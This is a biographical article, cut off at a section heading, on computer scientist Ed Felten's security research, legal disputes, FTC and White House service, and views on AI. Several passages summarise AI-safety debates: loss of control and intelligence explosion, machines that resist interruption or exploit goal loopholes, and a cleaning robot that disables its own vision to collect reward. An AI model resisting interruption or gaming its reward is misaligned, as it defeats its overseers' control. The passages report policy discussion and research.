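# Ed Felten: computer scientist, government technologist and adviser on AI policy

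## From parallel computing to security research and technology policy, 1985–2010

Edward W. Felten (born 1963) is an American computer scientist who taught at Princeton University from 1993 to 2021 and founded its Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). In 2011 and 2012 he was the first Chief Technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law. From 2015 to 2017 he was Deputy US Chief Technology Officer in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president. In 2018 he joined the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a five-member federal board that reviews whether counterterrorism programs respect privacy and civil liberties. He served until President Trump removed the board's Democratic members in January 2025. He also co-founded the blockchain company Offchain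 Labs and is its chief scientist. *Edward W. Felten*, Princeton's official biography, credits him with more than 150 research papers and three books.

### Parallel computing

Felten earned a bachelor's degree in physics from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 1985. He stayed there until 1989 to work on parallel computing, in which many processors work on one job at the same time. Princeton University's *Edward W. Felten*, a curriculum vitae from 2002, gives his post from 1986 as senior computing analyst on the Caltech Concurrent Computing Project. The earliest publication it lists, a 1988 work with Steve Otto, describes a parallel chess program.

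Parallel processors lose much of their advantage if they spend their time waiting for one another's messages. Felten worked on this problem at the University of Washington, where Ed Lazowska and John Zahorjan supervised his doctoral thesis. *Protocol Compilation* (1993) is about automating the protocols that parallel processors use to communicate.

Princeton hired him as an assistant professor the same year and promoted him to associate professor in 1999 and full professor in 2003. His first papers there dealt with operating systems, networks and caching, the choice of which data a computer keeps ready for quick access. He received a National Young Investigator award in 1994 and a Sloan Fellowship in 1997. Little of this early work concerned security, let alone policy, but in 1998 the Justice Department needed his detailed knowledge of how the parts of an operating system fit together.

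### Java and the move to security

Felten turned to security research after two graduate students, Drew Dean and Dan Wallach, told him in 1995 that web browsers and the new programming language Java had many exploitable weaknesses. *Ed Felten*, Princeton CITP's account of his career, traces all his later work in security and policy to the paper the three then wrote.

Most web pages at the time held text and pictures. Java, from Sun Microsystems, allowed a page to also carry a small program, called an applet, which the visitor's browser downloaded and ran. Because the visitor had not asked for the program and could not know what its author intended, Java had to restrict an applet's access to the computer's files, the network and the inner workings of the browser. Under the usual settings, an applet could open a network connection only to the server that had supplied it.

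In *Java Security*, Dean, Felten and Wallach (1996) showed that these limits failed in both browsers they examined, Sun's HotJava and Netscape Navigator, then the market leader. The rule on network connections mattered most for organizations that protect their internal computers with a firewall, which blocks traffic from outside. An applet on an employee's machine was already inside the firewall, so if it could connect to any computer, it could attack the machines the firewall protected. In HotJava, an applet could also learn the user's login name and often what software the computer had installed.

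Some of the flaws were ordinary programming errors. Others arose because browser features interacted in ways nobody had planned, or because the Java language followed different rules from its bytecode, the compiled form in which applets travel. Dean and colleagues traced the underlying problem to the design of Sun's and Netscape's systems, and the history of the repairs supports this view. Sun promised to fix one flaw they reported, but it remained in Sun's next release and in Netscape's browser, until Netscape issued a patch. Both companies also patched the faulty connection rule, but a different flaw reopened the hole.

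Responsible disclosure later became the name for reporting a flaw to the maker before publishing it. Princeton CITP calls Felten a pioneer of the practice and says some companies responded to his reports by threatening lawsuits. Felten also kept working on defenses. He wrote two books on Java security with Gary McGraw, and a 1997 paper with his students on better security architectures for Java won an Outstanding Paper Award at the main operating systems conference.

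### United States v. Microsoft

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft in 1998 for abusing its monopoly in PC operating systems. According to Collins, who covered the trial for the trade press, the central theory was that Microsoft had added its browser, Internet Explorer, to Windows because Netscape's browser might become a platform for a rival operating system. Microsoft replied that Internet Explorer was an integral part of Windows 98. The court therefore had to consider whether the browser could be removed, and the Justice Department retained Felten to answer that question. He received parts of the source code in August 1998.

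In his written statement of December 1998, *Testimony of Edward W. Felten*, Felten answered that the browser could be removed from both Windows 95 and Windows 98. The first retail version of Windows 95 had no browser. Users could remove the earliest versions of Internet Explorer by deleting the program file and its icons, and Microsoft itself had published instructions for removing versions 3 and 4. Windows 98 offered almost the same browsing as Windows 95 with version 4 installed, yet Microsoft supplied no way to remove the browser from Windows 98.

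Felten and two young assistants wrote a prototype program to remove Internet Explorer from Windows 98. The program, which Fellows put at 600 lines, deleted the main browser program and the icons that started it, and changed the settings that told Windows to open certain files with Internet Explorer. It also altered two shared program libraries so that Windows would use whatever browser the user had chosen. In Windows 98, someone who had made Netscape Navigator the default would still get Internet Explorer after clicking certain help links or menu items. Felten testified that with the program installed, Windows started normally and remained stable, Navigator worked fully, and a second program could restore Internet Explorer.

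Microsoft's spokesmen had a reply ready before the cross-examination. The Register (1998) quoted them as saying that Felten "did not actually remove Internet Explorer from Windows 98" and had only hidden some of what it did. This was partly true, because much of the code that Internet Explorer relied on was in shared libraries (files of functions that many programs use), which the prototype left largely in place.

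Felten gave two answers in his testimony. First, virtually every PC application mixes its own code with shared code, and Microsoft's handbook for software developers told them to leave shared files behind when removing a program because other programs might need them. Second, Microsoft had chosen to mix the code. One Windows library contained the code that drew the browser's windows and the code for the Start menu, but software is easy to rearrange, and Microsoft had moved a set of functions out of that library for the next version of Internet Explorer. He told the judge, "I know of no reason Microsoft was technologically compelled" to do it that way, according to Deseret News' *Court's expert* (1998).

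Felten had defined web browsing as using a window to call up any page by its address and follow links, so on his view the browser was gone when the user could no longer browse. Microsoft instead defined the browser by its code. Its better argument used Felten's definition. In a courtroom video, whose script The Register (1999) printed, the narrator said that users could still browse the web in several ways after running Felten's program, and that it had degraded functions of Windows unrelated to the Internet. Felten later returned to the stand with a revised version of the program. Tech Monitor reported that he accused Microsoft of repeatedly contradicting its own claim that the browser was integral to Windows.

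In findings of fact quoted by The Register (1999), Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson accepted that most consumers could be said to benefit from a browser at no extra charge. But he saw no benefit to consumers in Microsoft's refusal to offer Windows without the browser or to provide a way to uninstall it from Windows 98. He objected to the refusal to give consumers a choice, so his reasoning does not depend on whether Felten's program had deleted the browser or hidden it. According to Princeton CITP's summary, the case ended with a finding that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly by bundling its browser.

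### The SDMI challenge and the DMCA

After serving as an expert witness for the government in the Microsoft trial, Felten became a plaintiff in his next dispute. It arose from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 law that, among other things, restricts breaking technical locks on copyrighted works and distributing tools to do so. Felten and his Princeton colleague Andrew Appel had already argued in a September 2000 article that such locks interfere with lawful scholarship.

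That same month the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music-industry companies, invited the public to defeat six technologies for protecting recordings. Four were watermarks, slight changes to a recording that a listener cannot hear but a device can detect. A music player could then refuse a marked song if someone had compressed it. Entrants received a marked song and had to make the mark undetectable without changing how the song sounded. They had about three weeks and received no documentation. An automated system checked each entry and reported whether it had passed.

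In *Reading Between the Lines*, Craver, McGregor and colleagues reported that they had beaten all four watermarks and that emails from the automated judge confirmed it. The nine researchers came from Princeton and Rice universities and included Felten, Dean and Wallach. SDMI offered a small cash payment to successful entrants who signed a confidentiality agreement, but the team gave up the money to keep the right to publish. They also pointed out that SDMI had given entrants less information than a real infringer could have found.

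SDMI did not accept the result. Its rules required that the song lose no sound quality, and it argued that the automated judge could not show this, because a file wiped of all sound would also have no watermark. Craver and colleagues described the judge as testing for both watermark removal and sound quality. They had stronger evidence for one of the four watermarks, because their entries passed the "golden ear" listening test that SDMI ran after the challenge. For the other three, SDMI's objection leaves room for doubt about sound quality, but not about whether the watermarks were removed.

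The team planned to present its paper in April 2001 at the Information Hiding Workshop, an academic meeting in Pittsburgh. One of the watermarks was already in commercial use, and an executive of Verance, which made it, asked Felten to remove what he called "unnecessarily detailed information". Matthew Oppenheim, a senior lawyer at the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) who also acted for SDMI, then wrote in a letter of April 9 that disclosing anything learned in the challenge would break the click-through agreement that entrants had accepted and "could subject you and your research team" to action under the DMCA.

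Two weeks of talks between lawyers followed. According to the plaintiffs' account in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *Final Hearing Transcript, Felten v. RIAA* (2001), Rice hired outside counsel, and the workshop's program chair pulled the paper before a higher committee reversed the decision a day later. The researchers could then have presented the paper, but they withdrew it. On April 26 Felten instead read a statement in Pittsburgh, saying that the industry had threatened the authors, the conference organizers and the employers of both. The withdrawal kept little secret, because someone had leaked Oppenheim's letter and, as Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks* noted, one website already carried the full paper.

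In June the team sued, together with USENIX, an association of computing professionals that publishes such research. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, represented them. The plaintiffs asked the court to declare that the First Amendment protected their right to publish, and to strike down parts of the DMCA. In a statement the same day, kept in EFF's case archive, *Felten, et al., v. RIAA, et al*, the RIAA denied that it would have sued. The industry promised not to sue over a presentation at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2001, and the team finally presented the paper there.

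That promise cleared the way for the paper but undermined the lawsuit. A US federal court may decide only a real dispute between opposing parties. At the hearing on November 28, 2001, Judge Garrett Brown found no such dispute, because the defendants said they would not bring the lawsuit the plaintiffs feared. Felten's lawyer argued that the danger extended to future work. *Scientific American* had invited Felten to write an article, and because the magazine pays its writers, he might fall under the DMCA's criminal provisions, which cover violations for financial gain. Brown called such fears speculative and compared the plaintiffs' request to asking for advance immunity from bank fraud law for every paper one might submit to a bank. He dismissed the case for lack of standing because the plaintiffs had shown no injury and no credible threat of enforcement.

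EFF's *Judge Denies Scientists' Free Speech Rights* (2001) described the judge as "plainly hostile" and announced an appeal. The team dropped that plan the following February. EFF's *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002) cited the government's statement in court that "scientists attempting to study access control technologies" are not subject to the DMCA. Felten said that he would have preferred an enforceable ruling but would take the government and the industry at their word. The assurances resolved the dispute over his group's papers but left the constitutional question open, and another company could still send a similar letter to another researcher.

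### CDs, voting machines and laptop memory

Felten kept studying commercial products, increasingly with graduate students who led the work. In October 2005 the researcher Mark Russinovich revealed that copy-protection software on some Sony BMG music CDs hid itself on customers' Windows computers and exposed them to attack. In November, Felten and his student J. Alex Halderman showed that the uninstaller Sony BMG had released made matters worse by leaving behind a component that let any web page the user visited take control of the computer. The affair led to class action suits, enforcement by the FTC and the recall of millions of discs. It also showed that research on copy protection could help protect paying customers, which answered those who saw it only as a threat to copyright owners.

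In September 2006 Ariel Feldman, Halderman and Felten published a security analysis of the Diebold AccuVote-TS, one of the most widely used electronic voting machines in the United States. They showed that malicious software on a single machine could steal votes with little risk of detection, because it could also change the machine's logs and counters to match. A clean audit of the electronic records was therefore weak evidence that the count was correct. Such software could also spread from one machine to another on the removable memory cards that election officials used.

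Early in 2008 New Jersey election officials planned to send Felten and Appel machines made by Sequoia, another voting machine company. In March Sequoia wrote to Felten that the analysis would violate its license agreement with the county that had bought the machines, and that it would act to stop any analysis outside those terms and any publication about its software. Felten had never signed that agreement. The RIAA had also relied on a contract, the click-through agreement, alongside the DMCA. In April Felten reported that discrepancies in New Jersey's election records contradicted Sequoia's explanation of them. Appel became an expert witness in a long-running suit over the state's paperless machines, and in October 2010 he helped persuade a court to release an uncensored version of the expert report on their flaws.

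The best-known of these studies exposed a weakness in nearly every disk encryption product on the market, rather than in one company's. In February 2008 a team led by Halderman, with Felten as the senior author, showed that a computer's working memory keeps its contents for several seconds after the power goes off, and for far longer if the memory is very cold. Engineers had commonly assumed that it goes blank immediately. A laptop with an encrypted disk keeps the key in that memory while it is running, so a thief who took a laptop that was switched on, or only just switched off, could recover the key and read the disk. *Brave new world*, Shea's 2010 feature in Princeton's alumni magazine, described anxious calls from corporate technology chiefs across the country.

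### Freedom to Tinker and the Center for Information Technology Policy

Felten had spent the 2001–02 academic year at Stanford Law School, where he studied the history and purpose of laws like the DMCA. He planned to write a book but decided a blog would suit the subject better, and he named the blog *Freedom to Tinker*. The Sony BMG finding appeared there within weeks of the first revelations, much faster than a journal could have published it. The blog later became a Princeton publication with many authors.

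In 2006 Princeton gave Felten a joint appointment in computer science and in its school of public and international affairs, then called the Woodrow Wilson School. Princeton University's *Edward Felten* lists EFF's Pioneer Award in 2005, a fellowship of the Association for Computing Machinery in 2007, and election to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in 2011 and the National Academy of Engineering in 2013. From 2006 to 2010 he sat on the board of EFF, which had represented him in court.

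CITP grew out of the same interests, and out of informal lunches at which Princeton sociologists and computer scientists discussed technology and society. The engineering school and the Woodrow Wilson School governed it jointly. Felten told Shea that Harvard's larger Berkman Center was "dominated by lawyers and the legal mindset" and that CITP would bring "more technical horsepower". Its members often built things. When Stephen Schultze, later the center's associate director, complained in a 2009 talk that the federal courts charged eight cents a page for electronic copies of public documents, two graduate students, Tim Lee and Harlan Yu, produced a prototype remedy within a month. Their browser add-on, RECAP, saved each document that a user bought to a free public archive, which held more than two million documents by late 2010. RECAP also revealed that lawyers and courts had often failed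 to delete Social Security numbers and the names of minors, a problem that the fees had obscured. Lee then began training software to find the files most likely to contain such details.

The center had a budget of about $500,000 a year for staff, visiting fellows and events, including seed money from Microsoft, which Felten had testified against. When asked whether CITP could stay independent of its corporate donors, he cited peer review and how thoroughly its researchers explained their reasoning. That is a fair defense of the papers it publishes, but peer review cannot show which subjects a center decides not to study.

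Accounts differ on when CITP began. Princeton Alumni Weekly dates its creation to 2005, and *Felten Joins White House as Deputy Chief Technology Officer* (Huber, 2015), a Princeton announcement, dates the start of Felten's directorship to 2005 as well. Shea gives 2005–06, and other references give 2007 for both the center and his directorship. CITP's own biography of Felten gives no founding year but credits him with thirteen years as leader, apart from his two federal posts. He gave up the directorship in 2019, which suggests a start in 2005 or 2006 even if the thirteen years include his absences. His first absence began in January 2011, when he took leave from Princeton to join the FTC.

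## Technologist at the Federal Trade Commission and the White House, 2011–2017

### The FTC's first Chief Technologist

The FTC announced Felten's appointment to the new post of chief technologist in November 2010, and he began full-time work in January 2011. The agency's chairman, Jon Leibowitz, wanted someone who knew high-technology markets and computer security to advise on its upcoming recommendations and enforcement actions on online privacy. Felten would also advise on mergers between technology companies, according to Princeton University's *FTC appoints Princeton computer scientist Felten as chief technologist* (2010). He had been a part-time consultant to the agency since August 2010 and told Princeton that he wanted to "see the policy-making process from the inside". The appointment was for one year, but he stayed for about twenty months.

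Felten described himself as a senior policy adviser to Leibowitz and a "technology ambassador". He did not run the agency's computers. "I'm not the person whose phone buzzes when the network goes down," he said in a talk covered in Computerwoche's *FTC chief technologist Felten urges techies to enter, influence government*. In the same talk he offered technologists a "cluelessness scale" for the officials they would meet. Officials at level zero are not experts but can find experts and work with them, which Felten thought was where a general decision-maker ought to be. Those at level one recognize experts but cannot work with them, those at level two cannot tell experts from pseudo-experts, and those at level three do not realize that a field requires expertise at all. According to the abstract of his 2013 lecture, *Dr. Felten Goes To Washington*, policymakers do not always need to know how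 the Internet works.

The agency had few means of investigating technology companies on its own. According to eSchool News' *How a lone grad student scooped the government* (2012), a reprint of a ProPublica investigation, Felten was the only FTC official with a desktop computer that had unfiltered Internet access. Two of the agency's privacy technologists had asked for one, in 2010 and 2011, but the new machines they received were never connected. A new unit for the mobile phone sector had six people, including one technologist. When asked whether he had better technology at Princeton, Felten replied "Oh yes," according to eCampus News' reprint of the article. The FTC did not create an Office of Technology with its own staff and budget until 2023.

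### Do Not Track and the Google case

In December 2010, shortly before Felten started full time, the FTC's staff proposed Do Not Track, a browser setting that would let people opt out of tracking across the web. The proposal concerned third parties, companies whose advertisements or code appear on many unrelated websites. These companies can recognize the same browser on a news site and a shopping site and combine what they learn from both.

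In a ClickZ *Q&A* that month, Felten called the proposal "a consumer choice mechanism, not a blanket ban on tracking". He said users could opt out of third-party tracking for behavioral advertising, which selects ads based on a person's past browsing. A website could still track its own visitors and hire an outside company to measure its audience, provided that company did nothing else with the data.

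He also pointed out that some of the advertising industry's existing opt-outs stopped targeted ads but not tracking, so users who no longer saw such ads might wrongly conclude that nobody was collecting their data. If the industry set up a better system itself, the FTC would mainly pursue companies that lied about taking part, but if Congress ordered one, the agency would probably investigate improper tracking directly.

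Commissioner Rosch (2011) argued that the FTC should first gather reliable evidence on what tracking was taking place and which kinds consumers cared about, but the majority went ahead. The final privacy report of March 26, 2012 asked companies to build privacy into their products from the start, simplify consumers' choices and be more open about their use of data (Scott and Glist, 2012). It repeated the call for Do Not Track, which Microsoft, Mozilla and Apple had by then built into their browsers. Leibowitz had said that Felten would contribute to these recommendations. Felten's share of the drafting is hard to determine, but his part in the negotiations that followed is well documented.

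A browser's request has no effect unless websites agree on what it means and honor it. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, convened advertisers, browser makers, privacy advocates and regulators to settle this. The FTC's technology chief attended the group's entire meeting in Brussels. Open Rights Group's *Digital Privacy* interpreted the regulators' presence as a message that they were watching and wanted a negotiated result.

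Felten also tried to show that advertisers could do some of their work with less data. In July 2012 he wrote on the FTC's technology blog about frequency capping, which limits how often one person sees the same ad. Networks usually do this by tracking the person from site to site. According to a summary by IAPP (2012), an association of privacy professionals, he described two designs that would collect less, one keeping the information on the user's computer and the other on the ad network's servers. Wainberg (2012), who represented the advertising industry in the W3C group, recommended the "excellent" post to the other members and pointed them to a comment below it by Brian O'Kelley on the technical hurdles. The post gave the two sides something specific to discuss but did not settle whether the designs would work at an ad network's scale.

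By September 5, 2012, Felten was back at Princeton, and the computer scientist Steven Bellovin had succeeded him. Felten told the W3C group that he would remain a member on the FTC's behalf, now as a consultant. The talks went badly that fall. Future of Privacy Forum's *Do Not Track May Be Back on Track* quotes the *New York Times* describing "acrimonious discussions, name calling, and witch hunts". Industry representatives accused privacy advocates of trying to undermine online advertising, and the advocates accused the industry of bad faith.

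A major enforcement case from Felten's time there also concerned tracking. Apple's Safari browser blocked most third-party cookies, the small files that let a company recognize a returning browser, and Google had told Safari users that this would block its advertising cookie. The FTC (2012) said Google got around the block by "tricking" Safari into accepting a temporary cookie from DoubleClick, its advertising domain. Safari then accepted every other cookie from that domain, including the advertising cookie. In an October 2011 settlement over its social network Google Buzz, Google had agreed not to misrepresent how much control users had over their information. The FTC charged Google with violating the settlement order, and in August 2012 the company agreed to pay a $22.5 million civil penalty, a record for violating an FTC order.

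The FTC referred readers to Felten's blog for the technical details, but it had not discovered the practice itself. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford graduate student, found it, and the security consultant Ashkan Soltani confirmed it, according to Stanford CIS's *FTC Dings Google $22.5M in Safari Cookie Flap*. Felten could explain a finding to lawyers and the public, but one technologist could not make up for the agency's lack of investigators.

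### Why hashing does not make data anonymous

Felten's most lasting contribution at the FTC was probably an April 2012 blog post. Companies often claimed to have made personal data anonymous by hashing it. A hash function turns an input, such as a Social Security number, into a string of characters that looks random. The same input always gives the same output, and nobody knows a practical way to run the function backward.

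Felten explained in the FTC post that an analyst can find the original input by guessing, without running the hash function backward. For example, the fictional phone number 123-456-7890 becomes a string that begins 2813448c under one common hash function. Someone who finds that string in a supposedly anonymous file can hash 123-456-7888, then 123-456-7889, then 123-456-7890, and the third result will match. Guessing works because the list of possible inputs is short. There are only a billion possible nine-digit Social Security numbers, so a computer that tries ten million a second gets through all of them in 100 seconds. Felten wrote that it would take less time than getting a cup of coffee. An analyst can also hash the whole list in advance and then look up any number instantly.

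Readers of the post asked about adding a "salt", random data mixed in before hashing. Felten first agreed that a salt would help if the company kept it secret. The security researcher Dan Kaminsky objected that a salt is normally visible beside the hash, and that it prevents the analyst from preparing a list in advance but not from guessing. Felten accepted the correction and said that a company needs a properly generated secret that it protects. A secret of 128 random bits has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to guess.

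Peter Swire, a privacy scholar who later co-chaired the W3C group, raised a different case in the comments, arguing that hashing would protect the numbers from the many employees who may handle a company's records without knowing its secret. Felten replied that a company should simply not show the numbers to employees who do not need them.

In a second post, on pseudonyms, Felten wrote that even a hash nobody can reverse still identifies a person, because it is the same every time. A company can use it to follow someone from one visit to the next, like a false name that never changes. IAPP's *Felten* (2012) summarized the post. In September, Felten told the W3C group that hashing Internet addresses did not make them unlinkable either, with or without a salt.

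The FTC used the same reasoning in later cases. In 2015 it charged Nomi, which tracked shoppers through their phones and hashed each phone's identifying number before storing it, though the hash still singled out the phone. The FTC also charged the counseling service BetterHelp with sending hashed email addresses to Facebook while knowing that Facebook would undo the hashing and learn who was seeking therapy. In a July 2024 post describing both cases, FTC staff repeated Felten's warning and noted that reversing such a hash now takes seconds.

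### Deputy US Chief Technology Officer

Felten returned to government in May 2015 as Deputy US Chief Technology Officer in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Megan Smith, the US Chief Technology Officer, and Alexander Macgillivray, another deputy, announced the appointment in *The White House Names Dr. Ed Felten*. The deputies had no fixed portfolios. Felten said in an interview with Princeton University after he left, *Returning from Washington, Felten seeks dialogue between technology and policy* (2017), that they divided the work according to who knew the subject and who had time. Most of the staff had come from industry, universities or other agencies for a couple of years.

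Around the time Felten arrived at the White House, the government discovered that intruders had broken into the Office of Personnel Management, which held personnel and security clearance records for most of the government. Officials had to help the people whose data had leaked, many of them colleagues, and improve security in the longer term. Felten, a computer security specialist, worked on the second problem, which led to the Cybersecurity National Action Plan that President Obama announced in February 2016. He thought the plan was useful but that the government still had reason to worry. Each agency managed its own systems, and he concluded that some of that management should be unified.

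### The AI initiative

Felten spent less time on cybersecurity than he had expected and more on AI than on anything else. The White House started an initiative on AI and machine learning, and he was, in his words, "the quarterback for that". He gave several reasons for the initiative: companies such as Google and IBM were calling AI their most important subject, machines had begun to match people at tasks such as image recognition, and Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had warned in public that people might build a machine with superhuman intelligence and lose control of their future. But press coverage noted that Felten's announcement of the initiative left out scenarios in which AI threatens humanity.

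OSTP held five public workshops with universities and other partners between May 24 and July 7, 2016. The workshops covered law and governance in Seattle, social good in Washington, future applications in Palo Alto, safety and control in Pittsburgh, and social and economic effects in New York. More than 2,000 people attended in person. OSTP also asked the public for comments, and in September Felten and Terah Lyons, a policy adviser in the same office, published the 161 responses (Felten and Lyons 2016).

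The respondents disagreed about long-term risk, as shown by the selection in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI smarter than people. MIRI researcher Andrew Critch wrote that machine learning researchers needed more of the habits of computer security, where people routinely try to break their own systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed research on machines that do not resist interruption or exploit loopholes in their goals. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that "fanciful doomsday scenarios" had no place in serious policy discussions. Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said that most AI researchers doubted the prospect of superintelligence, but he called research on safer AI urgent and wanted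 a discipline of AI safety engineering.

A new Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence coordinated the work inside the government and wrote the initiative's main report. It was part of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the executive branch. Felten co-chaired the subcommittee with Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Twenty departments and agencies took part, including the Central Intelligence Agency and the Social Security Administration.

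### *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*

The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) came out on October 12, along with a separate plan for federally funded research. It contains 23 recommendations, none of which proposes a new regulator or a general AI law. Most respondents had advised against broad regulation. The subcommittee wanted agencies to check first whether existing rules covered the risk that AI added to a product, and to adapt them where they did not. If new requirements would raise costs or slow useful products, it wanted officials to look for ways to limit those effects without reducing safety. Because this approach requires regulators to understand the products, the subcommittee also asked agencies to bring technical experts into regulatory decisions at a senior level. Felten had held such a post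 at the FTC.

The subcommittee used an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt to explain how a system could be biased even if its developers were not. Suppose a company trains a program to detect false names, and the program learns that a first name that appears only once is more likely to be invented. A small ethnic group with its own first names will have more names that appear only once, so the program will wrongly reject more of its members, even if the data represent the population accurately. The subcommittee recommended that federal agencies test systems used for important decisions about individuals. It also recommended that agencies review their grant terms so that states and cities buying such systems with federal money get evidence that the systems are fair and effective.

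The discussion of safety drew on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper from that year whose first author, Dario Amodei, spoke at one of the workshops. The paper's running example is a cleaning robot. The robot may switch off its own vision if its designers reward it for seeing no mess, and it may learn habits in a factory that are dangerous in an office. The subcommittee saw the move from a controlled setting to an unpredictable one as a major challenge, and it urged AI researchers to learn from the engineers who build aircraft and power plants. Like Smith, it called for a mature field of AI safety engineering.

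The subcommittee proposed a study of how to train more AI workers from a wider range of backgrounds. Women earned 18 percent of computer science degrees, down from 37 percent in 1984, and made up 13.7 percent of participants at a leading AI conference in 2015. The subcommittee also recommended courses on ethics, security and privacy for AI students, and more federal money for basic research, because companies rarely pay for work whose benefits go largely to others.

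The report recommended that the government finish a single policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, consistent with international humanitarian law. It did not recommend a ban. A 2012 Defense Department directive already required senior officials' approval, both before development and before use, for any weapon that could select and attack targets by itself.

### General AI and long-term risk

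The subcommittee distinguished narrow AI, which handles specific tasks such as translation, from general AI, which it defined as a hypothetical future system whose apparently intelligent behavior is "at least as advanced as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks". It agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades". In the covering letter, Smith and the president's science adviser, John Holdren, called its arrival within 20 years "very unlikely".

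It also described the idea of an intelligence explosion or singularity, in which AI systems design ever more intelligent successors until machines are far more intelligent than people. In the worst version, humans lose control or die out. A footnote added that such explosive growth might not be possible and that machine intelligence might keep rising gradually even after passing the human level.

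The subcommittee concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent machines should have "little impact on current policy". It argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near and medium term whether or not the fears were justified: address present problems of security, privacy and safety, which would build the ability to handle larger ones, and fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. The subcommittee thought harmful superintelligence deserved some attention but "should not be the main driver of public policy for AI".

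This argument depends heavily on how soon general AI arrives. A government can learn from smaller problems first if general AI is decades away, but if it is close, the government may need measures that present problems would not justify, and the two sets of policies would then differ. The report's evidence made the long timeline less certain than the covering letter suggested. In a survey it cited, half of the AI researchers thought general AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040, four years after the letter's 20-year period ends. The subcommittee called such predictions highly uncertain.

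In case it was wrong, the subcommittee recommended that the government watch for milestones in AI, at home and abroad, and that companies warn officials when one was near. Researchers at the workshops had suggested several milestones, including a robot as good as a person at the full range of routine housecleaning and a single method that could do work that had previously needed several methods. The subcommittee also noted that competition might make companies more secretive, which would make progress harder to follow.

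MIRI called the result "very promising" and singled out the support for research on longer-term capabilities. It had reason to be pleased that a White House report discussed loss of control at all, although the same passage recommended that officials give the concern little weight. In a *Wired* interview that MIRI quoted, Obama similarly thought general AI was still a reasonably long way off but saw "some prudence" in looking for benchmarks that would show it was approaching.

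### AI and the economy

The October report left jobs mostly to a follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, which the White House published in December 2016. The subcommittee had also recommended the study. Felten's office was one of several that produced it. emptywheel's *The Future of Work Part 2* (2016), a critical post on a political blog, lists OSTP and the US Chief Technology Officer alongside the Council of Economic Advisers and two other White House policy councils. The available accounts do not separate Felten's contribution from that of the economists.

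The White House advisers expected AI to raise productivity, but they thought that the lowest-paid workers and those with less education were most likely to lose their jobs, with drivers as the main example. Without major changes in policy, most of the gains might go to people who were already rich. The advisers also raised the possibility that AI could drastically reduce the need for workers, and that society might then have to distribute resources by some means other than wages. The blog emptywheel complained of "weak wording and plenty of caveats" and pointed out that the advisers named new kinds of jobs without estimating how many there would be. Without those estimates, readers could not judge whether the new jobs could make up for the losses.

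### The case for public service

Felten returned to Princeton in 2017 and argued that "computer scientists need to develop a culture of government service". He said officials would make decisions about self-driving cars and AI with or without technical experts, but would be less informed without them.

His main example was HealthCare.gov, the federal health insurance website, which failed badly when it opened. A small team of outside engineers fixed it within a few months, helped by changes that gave more authority to technical staff already in the government. Officials then created the US Digital Service to send such teams to several agencies at once, and before a project was in serious trouble. The service grew to more than 200 people. One team worked on the backlog of veterans' health claims, which shrank as the engineers automated some steps and persuaded the bureaucracy to drop others.

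These cases are good evidence that skilled engineers can repair government systems quickly when officials give them authority. Felten's roles were advisory, and the value of advice is harder to measure. His warning about hashing reappeared in the FTC's work years later, but the Do Not Track talks he had joined broke down amid accusations. Felten said "it is very important to show up," but he did not claim that experts would always prevail.

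## Research, advice and public views on AI since 2017

The 2016 White House report had raised doubts about the singularity, or runaway growth in machine intelligence, only in a footnote. Back at Princeton, Felten made the case for doubt in four posts on *Freedom to Tinker*, starting in January 2018. He wrote them partly to try out ideas for an essay, and he answered some of the readers who disagreed.

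### Could growth become infinite?

Felten began with a 1965 argument by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it would design an even better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The writer Vernor Vinge later called this a singularity, a mathematical term for a point where a growth rate goes to infinity.

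In CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the opening post, Felten treated the theory as a claim about growth rates and asked whether the name could be literally true. Growth is exponential when the increase is proportional to what is already there. If M is machine intelligence, M₀ its starting level and k a constant, then:

dM/dt = kM, which gives M(t) = M₀e^(kt)

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. A savings account that pays 1 percent doubles in about 70 years, and an economy growing at 3 percent doubles in about 23. Under Moore's Law, a rule of thumb, computer speed and capacity double every 18 months. Fifty years therefore bring 33 doublings, a roughly ten-billion-fold increase, but the total is still finite at every date.

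Reaching infinity takes a stronger feedback. Felten made this point in words, but a simple equation shows it. Suppose growth is proportional to the square of intelligence:

dM/dt = kM², which gives M(t) = M₀ / (1 − kM₀t)

The denominator falls to zero at time 1/(kM₀), and M becomes infinite. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes ten years, the next takes five and the one after that two and a half, so infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years.

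Felten knew of no theoretical reason to expect such growth. He added that almost nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially, and that even faster-than-exponential growth need not reach infinity. For example, the function e^(t²) doubles faster and faster but is finite at every date.

In a comment on the post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that most measures of human output had grown faster than exponentially over the long run. World population once grew at 0.001 percent a year, then 0.01, then 0.1, then 1. Christiano agreed that growth rates could not rise forever, but thought the question was whether they could reach 10 or 100 percent a year before hitting a limit, which most people would call a singularity. Another reader, Marcelo Lima, wrote that the term meant the moment when machines surpass people and begin building better machines, whatever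 the rate. Felten had presented the literal version only as a first step, and few of his opponents held it, so his case rests on the later posts.

### Why self-improvement may not be enough

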